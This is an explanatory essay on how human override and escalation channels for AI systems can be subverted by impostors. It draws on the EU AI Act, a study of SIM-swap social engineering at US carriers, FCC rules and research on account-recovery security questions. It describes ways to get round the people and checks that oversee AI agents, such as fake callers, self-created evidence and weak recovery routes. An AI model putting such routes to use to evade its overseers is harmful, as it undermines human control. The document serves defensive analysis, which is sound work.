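# Human override and escalation channels in AI oversight, and how to secure them

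## Who can override an AI system, and how a request reaches them

Human oversight of AI means giving people the means to watch an automated system and correct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes in the term every mechanism by which people monitor or validate such a system, intervene while it runs, or override it. An override is a human decision that stops, reverses or permits something against the system's default behaviour. An overseer is a person who makes such decisions or reviews the system's actions. Usually somebody has to request an override. An override channel is the route by which the request reaches someone able to grant it, including the software that carries out the decision. Many channels involve escalation, which means passing a case from an AI system or a junior worker to a person with more authority.

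Someone who deceives an overseer can get the overseer to use their power on the deceiver's behalf. Security specialists call it social engineering when someone gets access or a decision by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking software.

Suppose a food wholesaler pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Any payment above €20,000 to a new bank account waits until a worker on the operations desk releases it. One Friday evening, a man calls the desk and says he is the duty manager. He says the software is holding the payment for an emergency repair to a cold store, and the stock will spoil overnight. The company lets workers release payments for exactly this kind of emergency. But if the caller is a thief and the worker releases the payment, the company loses the money even though the agent and the hold both worked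 as intended.

### Who holds the power

The most common overseer of an AI agent is its user, who approves actions one at a time. Mitchell and colleagues note that this user has to pursue a goal through the agent while also supervising it. Products vary considerably in how often they ask for the user's approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Three agents for software developers require explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents require it only at high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. HubSpot Breeze, a platform where businesses configure their own agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

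In appeals, a different person can override the system. When a bank's system refuses a loan or a platform's system closes an account, the person affected asks a member of staff to reverse the decision. The requester is normally a stranger to the organisation, so the member of staff cannot recognise their face or voice.

Operators and engineers can stop a system or roll it back to an earlier version. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only way to stop an agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Anyone with the power to stop one agent on such a platform can therefore stop them all, and a caller who persuades an engineer to stop one also stops the rest.

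A safeguard exemption lets a user or organisation use an AI system with some protections lifted. A developer might grant one, after vetting the applicant, to a security firm that needs a model to analyse malicious software. That one decision covers everything the holder does afterwards, whereas the wholesaler's worker releases a single payment.

Any check on requests has an impostor acceptance rate, the share of impostors' requests that the organisation grants, and a false refusal rate, the share of genuine requests that it refuses. Which error is worse depends on the request. For a held payment or an exemption, accepting an impostor is normally worse, since a genuine applicant who is refused mostly loses time. For an emergency stop, refusing a genuine request can be worse, because it leaves a malfunctioning system running, while a false stop causes some hours of downtime (which may be serious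 in a hospital or a power grid). A company that applies the same check to both kinds of request has probably made it too strict or too lax for one of them.

### Five stages of a request

A request for an override passes through five stages: a claim of identity, authentication, judgement, execution and notice.

A claim is what requesters say about who they are before anyone checks it. A caller gives a name and a position, and the number on the display may seem to confirm them. A worker who treats that number, or a sender's address, as proof has skipped verification, because people can falsify both. Some claims are too vague to check. If a request comes from "the night shift" or a shared mailbox, staff have no individual to verify or hold to account later.

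Authentication is checking that a requester is who he or she claims to be. The desk might ask for something the duty manager should know, such as a staff number, or for proof that he holds something, such as a registered phone. This fails when other people can get the same evidence, or when a worker under pressure waives the check. A strong check may also be undermined by a weak recovery route, which is the procedure for regaining access when the normal means of signing in is lost. If a manager can use that route by reporting a lost phone, an impostor can too. The check can also shut out the real manager on a night when the cold store has broken down.

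At the judgement stage, the overseer decides whether the requester may have what he asks for and whether the facts justify granting it. A genuine requester can still make a bad request, for instance because a supplier has lied to him. The overseer may also see too little to judge well. *Human in the loop*, meaning a person's involvement in an automated process, can refer to approving a plan, confirming a transaction or investigating an incident afterwards, and each role gives the person different information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that follow from it. Users who face repeated approval prompts also develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

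At the execution stage, the software carries out the decision, and it may do more than the overseer meant. It might release every held payment instead of one, or leave the hold switched off after the emergency. It might also act too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request made after an irreversible action as notification, which gives the human no control. An intruder who signs in with the overseer's login can go straight to execution without anyone reviewing the request. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes this danger in its threat model of oversight and adds that the system will attribute everything the intruder does to the overseer.

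Notice is the message telling the real duty manager, and perhaps his colleagues, that somebody has used his authority. Unless the desk contacted him earlier, this is the first he hears of the request, and he is the one person who knows whether he made it. Notice fails if it goes to contact details that the impostor supplied, or if nobody reads it until after the weekend. Even a prompt warning achieves little if the bank can no longer recall the money, so the value of this stage depends on how much the previous stage left reversible.

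### Who is asking, and what he may have

In a short telephone call, a worker can easily confuse authentication, which is establishing who the caller is, with authorisation, which is deciding whether that person may have what they ask for. The worker hears someone who sounds like a manager with a plausible need and settles both questions with one press of the button, although the two checks fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

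Suppose the wholesaler lets duty managers release up to €50,000. If the real duty manager asks for €80,000, the desk should refuse, however well he proves his identity. If a thief posing as the duty manager asks for €40,000, the limit won't stop him, because the real duty manager is allowed to release that much. Such limits usefully cap what an impostor can take, but they don't reveal that he is one. Better proof of identity can help catch impostors, but it doesn't stop a genuine employee who asks for something outside his remit or has taken a bribe.

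Approval prompts on a user's own screen raise the same issue less visibly. If a prompt relies on a sign-in from hours earlier, it records only that someone at that computer agreed, and anyone at the keyboard can use the account holder's permission.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These fall into two groups. The first, according to the law firm White & Case's summary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), is stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The second is systems under EU product-safety legislation (Annex I), such as those in medical devices or aviation equipment.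 The wholesaler's payment agent would probably belong to neither group.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either way the provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

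- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

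The last two items are override powers in the sense used above. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

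Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A wide exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It attributes the rule to the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The rule protects people from the system's errors and does not require a second person when someone asks for an override.

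None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, signed on 8 July and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

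Even when applied in full, the two articles contain no rule on how the overseer should establish who is asking for their power to be used, which is what the operations desk needs to know. They give the overseer that power and require them to have competence and authority. A deployer could meet every point in the list above and still release a payment to a caller whose identity nobody had checked.

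### Several routes to one button

Organisations usually have more than one way to request an override. The duty manager might sign in to a staff portal with a phishing-resistant credential. This is a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine service, so he cannot read it out to anyone or type it into a fake site. He might instead ask the desk to ring him back on the number in the staff directory, or just telephone and answer a question or two.

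Let *p_i* be route *i*'s impostor acceptance rate, the probability that an impostor who tries it is accepted. An impostor who knows the routes and picks the best one succeeds with probability max *p_i*. If the outcomes are independent, one who tries them all succeeds with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), because he fails only if he is rejected on every route.

Suppose an impostor has a 1% chance of success through the portal, 2% through the return call and 30% through the plain telephone call. These figures are invented for illustration. His best single route gives him a 30% chance, and trying all three gives him 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.70), or about 32%. The table shows the effect of various improvements.

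| Change | Acceptance rates of the three routes | Impostor picks the best route | Impostor tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1%, 2%, 30% | 30% | 32.1% |
| Halve the rates of the two strong routes | 0.5%, 1%, 30% | 30% | 31.0% |
| Make the two strong routes perfect | 0%, 0%, 30% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Cut the weak route to a tenth | 1%, 2%, 3% | 3% | 5.9% |

If a company spent its whole security budget on making the portal and the return call flawless, it would lower the impostor's chances by about two percentage points. The quality of an organisation's best check is therefore a poor guide to its safety.

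The assumption of independence matters little here, because the chance of getting in by at least one route lies between the largest *p_i* and the sum of them all, or between 30% and 33%, however the outcomes are correlated. Other assumptions matter more. An impostor who does not know which route is weak and picks one at random succeeds only 11% of the time, but only until he learns which one it is. A refusal may end his attempts if it puts the staff on alert, but it improves his odds if he learns from it what the next worker will ask. An acceptance rate also means little without a limit on the number of attempts, since at 2% per attempt, twenty independent attempts have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

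### The claim, and where evidence for it can come from

An impostor may do better by persuading a person with override power than by attacking the software or stealing a credential, which would make the human channel the weakest part of AI oversight. This is plausible because, unlike a cryptographic key, a worker can make exceptions. But it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between organisations. Some may train and equip the staff who handle override requests so well that stealing a login is easier. In others, the larger danger may be a genuine overseer who has stopped reading the prompts.

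Research on AI oversight cannot yet show how easily an impostor could persuade someone to stop an AI system. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, write that systematic security investigations of human oversight are still missing. Their analysis is theoretical and measures no success rates. Staufer and colleagues relied on published documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behave. For 23 of the 30 agents, they found no information on third-party testing. A documented stop button is evidence that somebody can stop the agent, but finding out who could persuade that person to press it requires data on how often impostors try and how often they succeed.

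Phone carriers, online services and company help desks have had the same problem for much longer. Their staff, or their automated procedures, can make an exception for a person who fails the normal check, and researchers and investigators have measured or documented how impostors exploit this. The closest comparison for AI oversight depends on the role. Someone who appeals against an automated decision, or applies for a safeguard exemption, is a stranger making a case, much like a customer at a phone shop. An engineer who gets a call asking him to roll back a system is like a help-desk worker. When an agent's user approves its actions on his own screen, an impostor has no one to call and must take over the user's account, so the nearest comparison is account recovery.

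## How impostors passed identity checks at phone carriers

A mobile carrier links each phone number to a SIM card, which identifies a phone to the network. When a customer's card fails or the phone goes missing, the carrier moves the number to a new card, and calls and texts go to whichever device holds that card. Most of these SIM swaps are routine, but an impostor who obtains one receives the owner's calls and texts, including one-time codes from banks and other services. T-Mobile paid $33 million after a SIM swap cost one customer $38 million in cryptocurrency, according to Keverenge (2026), in *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*.

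A SIM swap requested by phone has the same structure as an override request. By default, the carrier keeps a number on its current SIM card, but a customer-service worker can move it for a stranger who gives a name and a reason. Researchers acting as impostors made this request to phone carriers many times and counted how often it worked, an experiment that has not yet been done for AI oversight.

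### Fifty calls to five carriers

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) tested how five US carriers checked callers who wanted a new SIM card. The Princeton researchers created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon, for a total of fifty accounts. Prepaid accounts need no credit check, so one team could open many of them. The team made and received calls and texts on each account for at least a week to give it a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants then called each carrier's customer service and asked for a SIM swap on every account.

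All the callers followed one script, reporting a faulty SIM card and asking to switch to a new one they already had. They knew the customer's name and phone number, and could use only what an outsider might learn or arrange without bypassing any security measure. When a worker asked for something else, they claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. They did not fake the number they were calling from, ask for a manager or pressure anyone. If the worker agreed to the swap, the team made test calls on the old and new phones to confirm that the service had moved.

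The carriers granted 39 of the 50 requests. The table shows what staff had accepted as proof in each successful call.

| Carrier | Swaps granted, out of 10 | Accepted recent calls | Accepted last payment | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All five | 39 | 21 | 9 | 9 |

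Ten calls per carrier give only a rough estimate of how often each one accepts impostors. If each call reached an employee chosen independently at random, ten successes in ten calls are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate above 69%. The range is 26% to 88% for Tracfone and 7% to 65% for US Mobile. The results therefore separate the three large carriers from US Mobile, but they cannot show whether US Mobile was stricter than Tracfone. The overall figure of 78% gives each carrier equal weight, although their shares of the US market are not equal.

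### Evidence that an outsider can create

Staff at the five carriers asked for many kinds of proof, including a date of birth, a street address, the last digits of a payment card, the serial number of the phone or SIM card, a PIN, and a one-time code sent by text or email. The callers could supply none of these. Thirty of the 39 successful attempts depended on two other questions, about the customer's recent calls and the last payment on the account.

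An impostor can influence the answers to both questions, even though the questions seem to ask for private knowledge. Anyone who calls a number adds an incoming call to its record, and staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon accepted incoming calls as proof on four occasions. They usually asked about outgoing calls, but an impostor can create those too by getting the customer to call a number the impostor knows. T-Mobile required only the last four digits of one recently dialled number, while Verizon required two numbers in full. Every carrier in the study except US Mobile also let people add credit to an account without proving who they were, so the impostor might have made the most recent payment.

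Security specialists already knew that impostors can look up or buy personal details. Lee and colleagues consider it a more severe weakness to accept evidence that an outsider can create, such as a payment into the customer's account. An impostor can't use a date of birth unless someone has leaked it, and a careful customer may have kept it private, but even a careful customer can't stop a stranger from making a payment.

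How much an answer is worth depends on how much more often genuine customers give it than impostors do. In terms of odds:

odds that the caller is genuine, after a correct answer = odds before × P(correct | genuine) ÷ P(correct | impostor)

Suppose, using invented figures, that genuine customers remember their PIN in 80% of calls and impostors guess it in 1%. A correct PIN then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 80. If impostors can describe the last payment as well as customers can, a correct description leaves the odds unchanged. A prompt and precise answer may even lower them slightly, because an impostor who made the payment yesterday knows the exact amount, whereas a genuine customer may have forgotten it.

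The food wholesaler's operations desk would make the same mistake if it asked callers to name the last invoice the payment agent processed, because any supplier can send an invoice and then name it on the call.

For more than a decade, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had barred carriers from relying on readily available biographical details or account information when a customer asked for call records. Lee and colleagues observe that carriers were still using such details to authenticate SIM swaps in 2019. An impostor might therefore have faced a stricter check when asking for a customer's call records than when taking over the customer's number.

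### One correct answer cancelled the failures before it

In every successful swap, the caller had passed at most one challenge and failed all the earlier ones. The pattern is clearest at T-Mobile, where staff in all ten calls asked for the PIN, then a one-time code, then a recently dialled number. The callers could not give the PIN or the code, but they could give a recently dialled number, and T-Mobile made the swap.

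When a caller has to pass only one of several challenges, each challenge works like a separate override route, and an impostor's chances depend largely on the easiest one. Replacing four-digit PINs with ten-digit ones gains a carrier almost nothing if callers who fail the PIN can still answer an easy question instead. Requiring callers to pass every challenge would make impostors far less likely to succeed, but it would also shut out many genuine customers.

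Carriers offer alternatives because people forget PINs, and a customer with a faulty SIM card may be unable to receive a code on that phone. A failed challenge is evidence, though not proof, that the caller is an impostor. On the invented figures above, 20% of genuine customers and 99% of impostors fail the PIN question, so a failure divides the odds that the caller is genuine by about five. If the worker began with odds of 99 to 1 in the caller's favour, they are now about 20 to 1. A correct answer about a call that anyone could have arranged leaves those odds unchanged. The worker therefore has more reason to doubt the caller at the end of the procedure than at the beginning, but the procedure still requires them to grant the request.

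The workers at T-Mobile appear to have followed the company's rules. The problem was which answers the company accepted and how it combined them, so better discipline would not have changed the outcome. Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers stop letting callers try one authentication method after another. They also recommended that carriers respond to failed attempts, for example by delaying the SIM swap for 24 hours and notifying the customer, or by refusing further requests for a time.

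### When staff skipped the check

At Tracfone and US Mobile, the problem was instead that staff did not enforce the checks. Neither company asked a question that the simulated impostor could answer, so the impostor would have failed on all 20 calls if staff had insisted on a correct answer. In nine of the calls, the worker moved the number without one. Some workers had forgotten to authenticate the caller.

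The companies' software carried out these swaps anyway. Lee and colleagues infer that the back-end systems did not enforce authentication before a change to the account. The check existed as an instruction to employees, and the software acted on a worker's command whether or not the worker had done the check. A harder question would have made no difference in those nine calls, because the worker would have forgotten to ask it too. The researchers recommended better training but stressed that it was not sufficient without technical safeguards.

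When the outcome depends on who answers the phone, an impostor who reaches a careful worker can hang up and try again. At US Mobile's observed success rate of three in ten, the chance of at least one success is about 66% after three calls and 83% after five. At Tracfone's rate of six in ten, it is 94% after three calls. These figures assume that earlier failures don't affect later calls. A carrier can change that by recording failed attempts where the next worker will see them, which is much easier than making every worker infallible.

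Staff also gave away answers. One AT&T worker told the caller the months when the account was activated and last paid, allowed several guesses at the day, and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. In several calls, US Mobile workers disclosed all or part of a billing or email address before authenticating the caller. They offered the details as hints and said the caller would pass after remembering the rest. They were probably trying to help a customer with a broken phone. Workers could give these hints only because their screens showed the correct answers, and Lee and colleagues advised carriers to hide customer information from staff until the caller has passed.

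A real impostor might have succeeded more often at Tracfone and US Mobile than the research assistants did. Nearly all of the challenges at these two companies used details that people can find in public records and online profiles. The research assistants deliberately looked nothing up, which partly explains the low success counts in the table.

### What a stolen number opened on 145 websites

Other companies' practices determine how much damage a SIM swap does. In the second half of the study, the researchers examined websites that send sign-in codes to a phone. They started from TwoFactorAuth.org, an open-source list of more than 1,300 sites. Of these, 774 offered multi-factor authentication, in which a user signs in with something besides a password, and 361 offered it by text message. The team could analyse 145 of them. The rest required identity documents, payment or a business account,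 or were duplicates. The researchers opened an account at each of the 145 sites and went through the sign-in options, enrolment, login and account recovery.

They then classified each configuration by what a person who had taken over the phone number would still need:

- In a secure configuration, the number is no help. The user signs in with a stronger method, such as an authenticator app that generates codes on the device, and nobody can recover the account by text message.
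- In an insecure configuration, the impostor also needs the password.
- In a doubly insecure configuration, the number is enough, because the site both resets the password and delivers the second code by text message.

Seventeen websites allowed doubly insecure configurations, and 13 of those recommended one or set it as the default. A customer of such a site has apparently protected the account with two independent things, a password and a phone. Suppose an impostor has a 5% chance of obtaining the password and a 2% chance of obtaining a SIM swap. If the two are independent, an account that really requires both has a 0.1% chance of falling. On a doubly insecure site, the chance is 2%, because the swap supplies the password as well. (These figures too are invented.)

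Weaker arrangements were common beyond the 17 sites. Of the 145 sites, 83 recommended or required an insecure configuration, although only 14 sites had no alternative to text messages. Ten sites recommended a secure method but also suggested an insecure backup, which an impostor could use instead.

Seven sites enrolled users in text-message codes without telling them, using a phone number they had given for account recovery or while signing up for a different authentication method. Users who had chosen an authenticator app stayed enrolled in text-message codes as well. At four of the sites, this automatic enrolment made the account doubly insecure.

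Lee and colleagues assessed these sites by analysing their sign-in and recovery procedures. The 145 sites were ones that an outsider could join easily, not a random sample, so the study doesn't estimate how common the flaw was across the web. They notified the 17 companies in January 2020. According to the published abstract, nine had left the vulnerability in place, which they attribute to failures in how companies handle such reports.

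Together, the two halves of the study show why carriers may have thought a light check was reasonable. A worker who grants a SIM swap sees a customer with a broken phone who needs a small repair. The worker does not see the email and cryptocurrency accounts that depend on the number, because those accounts are with other companies. Lee and colleagues describe this as scope creep, in which websites began using phone numbers for security and carriers did not strengthen their checks to match.

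### How far the 2019 results reach

The study covers prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US wireless connections in the third quarter of 2019, or about 77 million. To check whether monthly contract customers were better protected, the researchers opened one such account each at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, switched on every safeguard they could find, and called each carrier in December 2019. AT&T's identity check still included recently dialled numbers. The researchers concluded, "very tentatively", that some carriers may have authenticated contract customers more strictly, and one call per carrier is too little evidence for a stronger conclusion.

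Prepaid customers could do little to protect themselves. In September 2019, Lee and colleagues opened one more prepaid account at each of the five carriers and asked for extra protection against SIM swaps. None of the carriers offered any beyond the features already on the earlier accounts. Prepaid plans attract people with low incomes or poor credit, and the team suggests that weak authentication put those customers at greater risk.

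The researchers regard their success rates as a lower bound because real impostors may have bought the customer's personal details, may fake the number they call from, or may insist on speaking to a manager. That is fair as a description of the carriers' checks, but the test made it easier than in real life to get the customer to call an unfamiliar number. The same research assistant played both the impostor and the customer, so the study did not measure how often a real customer would make that call. Where staff asked about outgoing calls, the results show what the carrier would accept, but not how often an impostor could get the customer to cooperate. Checks based on payments or incoming calls don't require that cooperation.

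The study also did not test genuine customers, so it measured how often carriers accepted impostors but not how often they refused real customers. It therefore cannot show how many people would have lost their service if the carriers had insisted on a PIN. A regulator or manager choosing a stricter check would need both rates.

The experiment also left out dishonest employees. The privacy group EPIC wrote in public comments that SIM swaps typically involve an employee who is either fooled or complicit. Fixing the questions staff ask would stop only the impostors who rely on fooling them.

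Finally, the calls are more than seven years old, and at least one finding was out of date before the paper appeared. The researchers notified the carriers in July 2019 and presented the results to major carriers in person that September. All ten T-Mobile swaps in the study had depended on call logs, but in January 2020 the company told the researchers that, after reviewing their work, it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers.

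### The FCC's rules and their delays

In October 2021 the US regulator proposed requiring all wireless carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new device or a new carrier, and to notify customers immediately of any such request (FCC, 2021). The proposal treated moves to a new carrier, known as port-outs, as a similar danger to moves to a new device, because an impostor can use either to take a number. Lee notes in a slide presentation that the rulemaking cited the Princeton study.

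The final rules, adopted in FCC (2023), keep both of those requirements and add others, several of which correspond closely to failures in the test calls. Carriers must have a process for handling failed authentication, according to the telecoms-risk site Commsrisk, and must let customers prohibit SIM changes and port-outs. They must also prevent employees who take calls from seeing customer information until the caller has been authenticated, according to a summary in the National Law Review. That rule would have prevented the AT&T worker who helped a caller guess a date from seeing the date.

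Some of the duties go beyond what the callers tested. Carriers must train staff to recognise SIM-swap fraud and give customers a clear way to report it. They must also keep records of SIM-change requests, and of how they authenticated them, for at least three years. If a carrier also learned which requests were fraudulent, it could use these records to work out how often each authentication method had let an impostor through. The Princeton team made fifty phone calls to get a rough estimate of this.

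The rules appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 8 December 2023 and took effect on 8 January 2024, except for ten provisions that the FCC lists as "delayed indefinitely". Four are in its rules on transferring numbers between carriers and six are in its rules on SIM changes. All ten involve collecting information, which under US law requires a review by the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. The FCC said it would announce their effective date in a later notice.

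Carriers had six months from the effective date to comply with everything else, as LexBlog reported at the time, so their deadline was 8 July 2024. In June 2024, several trade associations asked the FCC to postpone every deadline until 10 March 2025 or until the budget office had finished. The FCC's Wireline Competition Bureau granted only part of the request, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024).

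A notice announcing the rules' effective and compliance dates appeared in the Federal Register on 17 November 2026, almost three years after the rules were published, five after they were proposed, and more than seven after the Princeton callers had shown the carriers what was wrong. The rules were not yet binding in 2023, so that year is the wrong starting point for measuring their effect on fraud statistics. After the rules were adopted, Commsrisk had complained that US consumers should get the new controls as soon as possible.

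### T-Mobile's reported decline

Carriers could improve without waiting for the regulator, and T-Mobile says it has. In *Advancing Cybersecurity at T-Mobile*, published on 2 November 2026, the company reports that successful SIM-swap attacks on its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022. If that is right, a company that granted ten out of ten fraudulent requests in 2019 has nearly eliminated the problem, which shows that a channel run by people does not have to stay weak.

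The figure comes from T-Mobile's internal data, as EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (2026) notes, so it can include only the successful attacks the company knows about. The percentage also doesn't show how many attacks still succeed, since a 99% fall could leave ten victims a year or a thousand.

Successful attacks can fall because criminals make fewer attempts, even if the impostor acceptance rate (the share of attempts that succeed) stays the same. If attempts and the acceptance rate both fell by 90%, successful attacks would fall by 99%, and the checks would account for only part of the drop. Criminals may have moved to other carriers or to other kinds of fraud. T-Mobile reported a 37% rise in attempted intrusions over a recent twelve-month period and a 35% fall in attempts using credentials, but EconoTimes notes that these figures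 measure different kinds of activity separately. Neither figure counts attempted SIM swaps.

The figure doesn't show which measure worked. Keverenge reports that T-Mobile credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification, and the account features SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection. During the same years, the company also moved nearly all its employees to phishing-resistant hardware keys and required each to confirm their identity with a selfie and a government document before receiving credentials. It reports that thefts of employee credentials through phishing fell by more than 99%. That could also have reduced SIM swaps if some impostors had been using stolen staff logins instead of persuading staff. In 2022 the company restricted customers' ability to move their own numbers to new SIM cards, and in 2025 it restored that ability through its app. Because these changes overlapped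 and no group of customers stayed under the old procedure for comparison, the decline is evidence for the package as a whole.

The FCC's ten postponed provisions probably did not cause it. T-Mobile published its figure two weeks before the FCC's notice of the compliance dates, although the company may have started preparing for the rules much earlier.

National statistics give an imperfect outside check on T-Mobile's account. A post on Verizon's customer forum, *Request for FIDO2 Standard Support*, lists the FBI's annual counts of SIM-swap complaints: 1,611 in 2021, 2,026 in 2022 and 1,075 in 2023. Reported losses were above $72 million in 2022 and above $48 million in 2023. Complaints fell by 47% from 2022 to 2023, the first year of the period T-Mobile describes. The counts cover all carriers and include only victims who reported to the FBI, so they are consistent with a large improvement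 at T-Mobile but cannot confirm its size.

T-Mobile acknowledges that incidents involving targeted attacks and social engineering still occur, according to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026).

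## How account recovery gets round strong sign-in

To approve an AI agent's actions in the user's place, an impostor has to get into the user's account. If he can't get past the sign-in page, he can try account recovery, claiming to be the owner and to have lost a password or phone.

### Why recovery sets a ceiling

Every sign-in system needs a way to deal with people who forget a password, break a phone or lose a security key. One option is to refuse them. According to IDPro, an association of digital-identity professionals, a Reddit user who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes has lost the account for good. That may be tolerable for an account used to post comments, but the food wholesaler can't shut its operations desk because the duty manager lost his phone. Somebody will issue him a new login, and the way they do it is the company's recovery route, whether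 or not anyone has written it down.

Account recovery has to work for people who cannot provide the evidence required for normal sign-in, such as a security key they have lost. The company must therefore accept something else, such as an emailed link or the answer to a question, and anyone who can produce that gets in. A phishing-resistant credential can make the sign-in page almost impossible to get past, but it does not strengthen the recovery route, and the account can never be safer than that route.

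Stronger sign-in also increases the share of recovery claims that come from impostors. Suppose, using invented figures, that owners make 99,900 of every 100,000 attempts to enter accounts and impostors make the other 100. Owners have lost their credential in 1% of their attempts, so 999 of those attempts lead to recovery. If no impostor can pass the sign-in page, all 100 impostor attempts lead there too. Impostors then make about one in 11 recovery claims, compared with one in 1,000 sign-in attempts. Recovery is also where the service has the least evidence about who someone is.

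Account recovery can partly make up for this by being slow. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for sign-in, accept that recovery will be less convenient than signing in and may involve long waits, since people should rarely need it. A wait gives the real owner time to object. But a delay is easier to accept for someone locked out of a photo archive than for a duty manager who has to release a payment tonight, and a company with urgent overrides will be tempted to make recovery quick.

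Another difficulty is that the backup proof of identity can be lost along with the original. A spare security key is no use if it was in the same stolen bag as the phone. *Indoor Space Authentication by ISS-based Keypoint Extraction from 3D Point Clouds* (March 2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on keeping a particular device, though it acknowledges that the method needs substantial further work. The owner registers a room, such as an office, and later regains access by scanning it again with any device that has a laser depth sensor. A colleague who can enter the same office could presumably use the method to gain access too.

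### What Google found in its own security questions

For years, account recovery relied on facts the owner was supposed to remember. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, noted that the four most popular webmail providers (AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) all used personal questions to reset passwords. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, used Google's records for the first large study of how such questions performed in real use.

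Bonneau and colleagues measured guessing and forgetting separately. They analysed hundreds of millions of answers to measure guessing, with more than 100,000 in each group, according to their slides. They used about 11 million recovery claims from 2013 to measure forgetting.

The guesser in their analysis knows how popular each answer is but nothing about the account's owner, so he tries the answers in order of popularity. If *p*ᵢ is the share of users who gave the *i*-th most common answer, his chance of success within *n* guesses is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ. The researchers put two of the questions to 1,000 people through a crowdsourcing service to find out whether an outsider could learn these shares. The survey took less than a day and cost $100, according to Colyer's (2016) blog post on the paper, and the replies predicted Google users' answers well.

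The answers to some security questions were easy to guess. *New Research*, a post by two of the study's researchers (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), reports that a single guess of "pizza" would have matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users. Ten guesses would have found the first teacher's name for nearly 24% of Arabic speakers, the father's middle name for 21% of Spanish speakers and the city of birth for 39% of Korean speakers.

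Colyer reports that one guess at the security question asking for a frequent-flyer number was right for 4.2% of English-speaking users, even though every customer's real number should be different. Many people had not given a real number. In a survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 37% of those who admitted to giving false answers said they had wanted to make their answers harder to guess. But people invent false answers in predictable ways, which made the questions weaker overall.

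Account owners also forgot their answers. Among English-speaking users in the US, 40% could not give their answer when they needed it, and Colyer puts the success rate in France at only 44%. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that the success rate for "Favorite food?" fell from 74% after a month to 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Made-up answers were harder to remember than true ones.

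The table shows both kinds of error. The figures come from Bursztein and Caron, except those for guesses at the frequent-flyer number, which come from Colyer. The last column divides the owner's chance of answering correctly by the impostor's. As with the phone carriers' questions, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the claimant is genuine by this ratio.

| Question | Owners who recall the answer | Impostor's chance | Ratio |
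|---|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% in ten guesses | about 11 |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% in ten guesses | about 5 |
| Both of these | 59% | 1% in ten guesses | about 59 |
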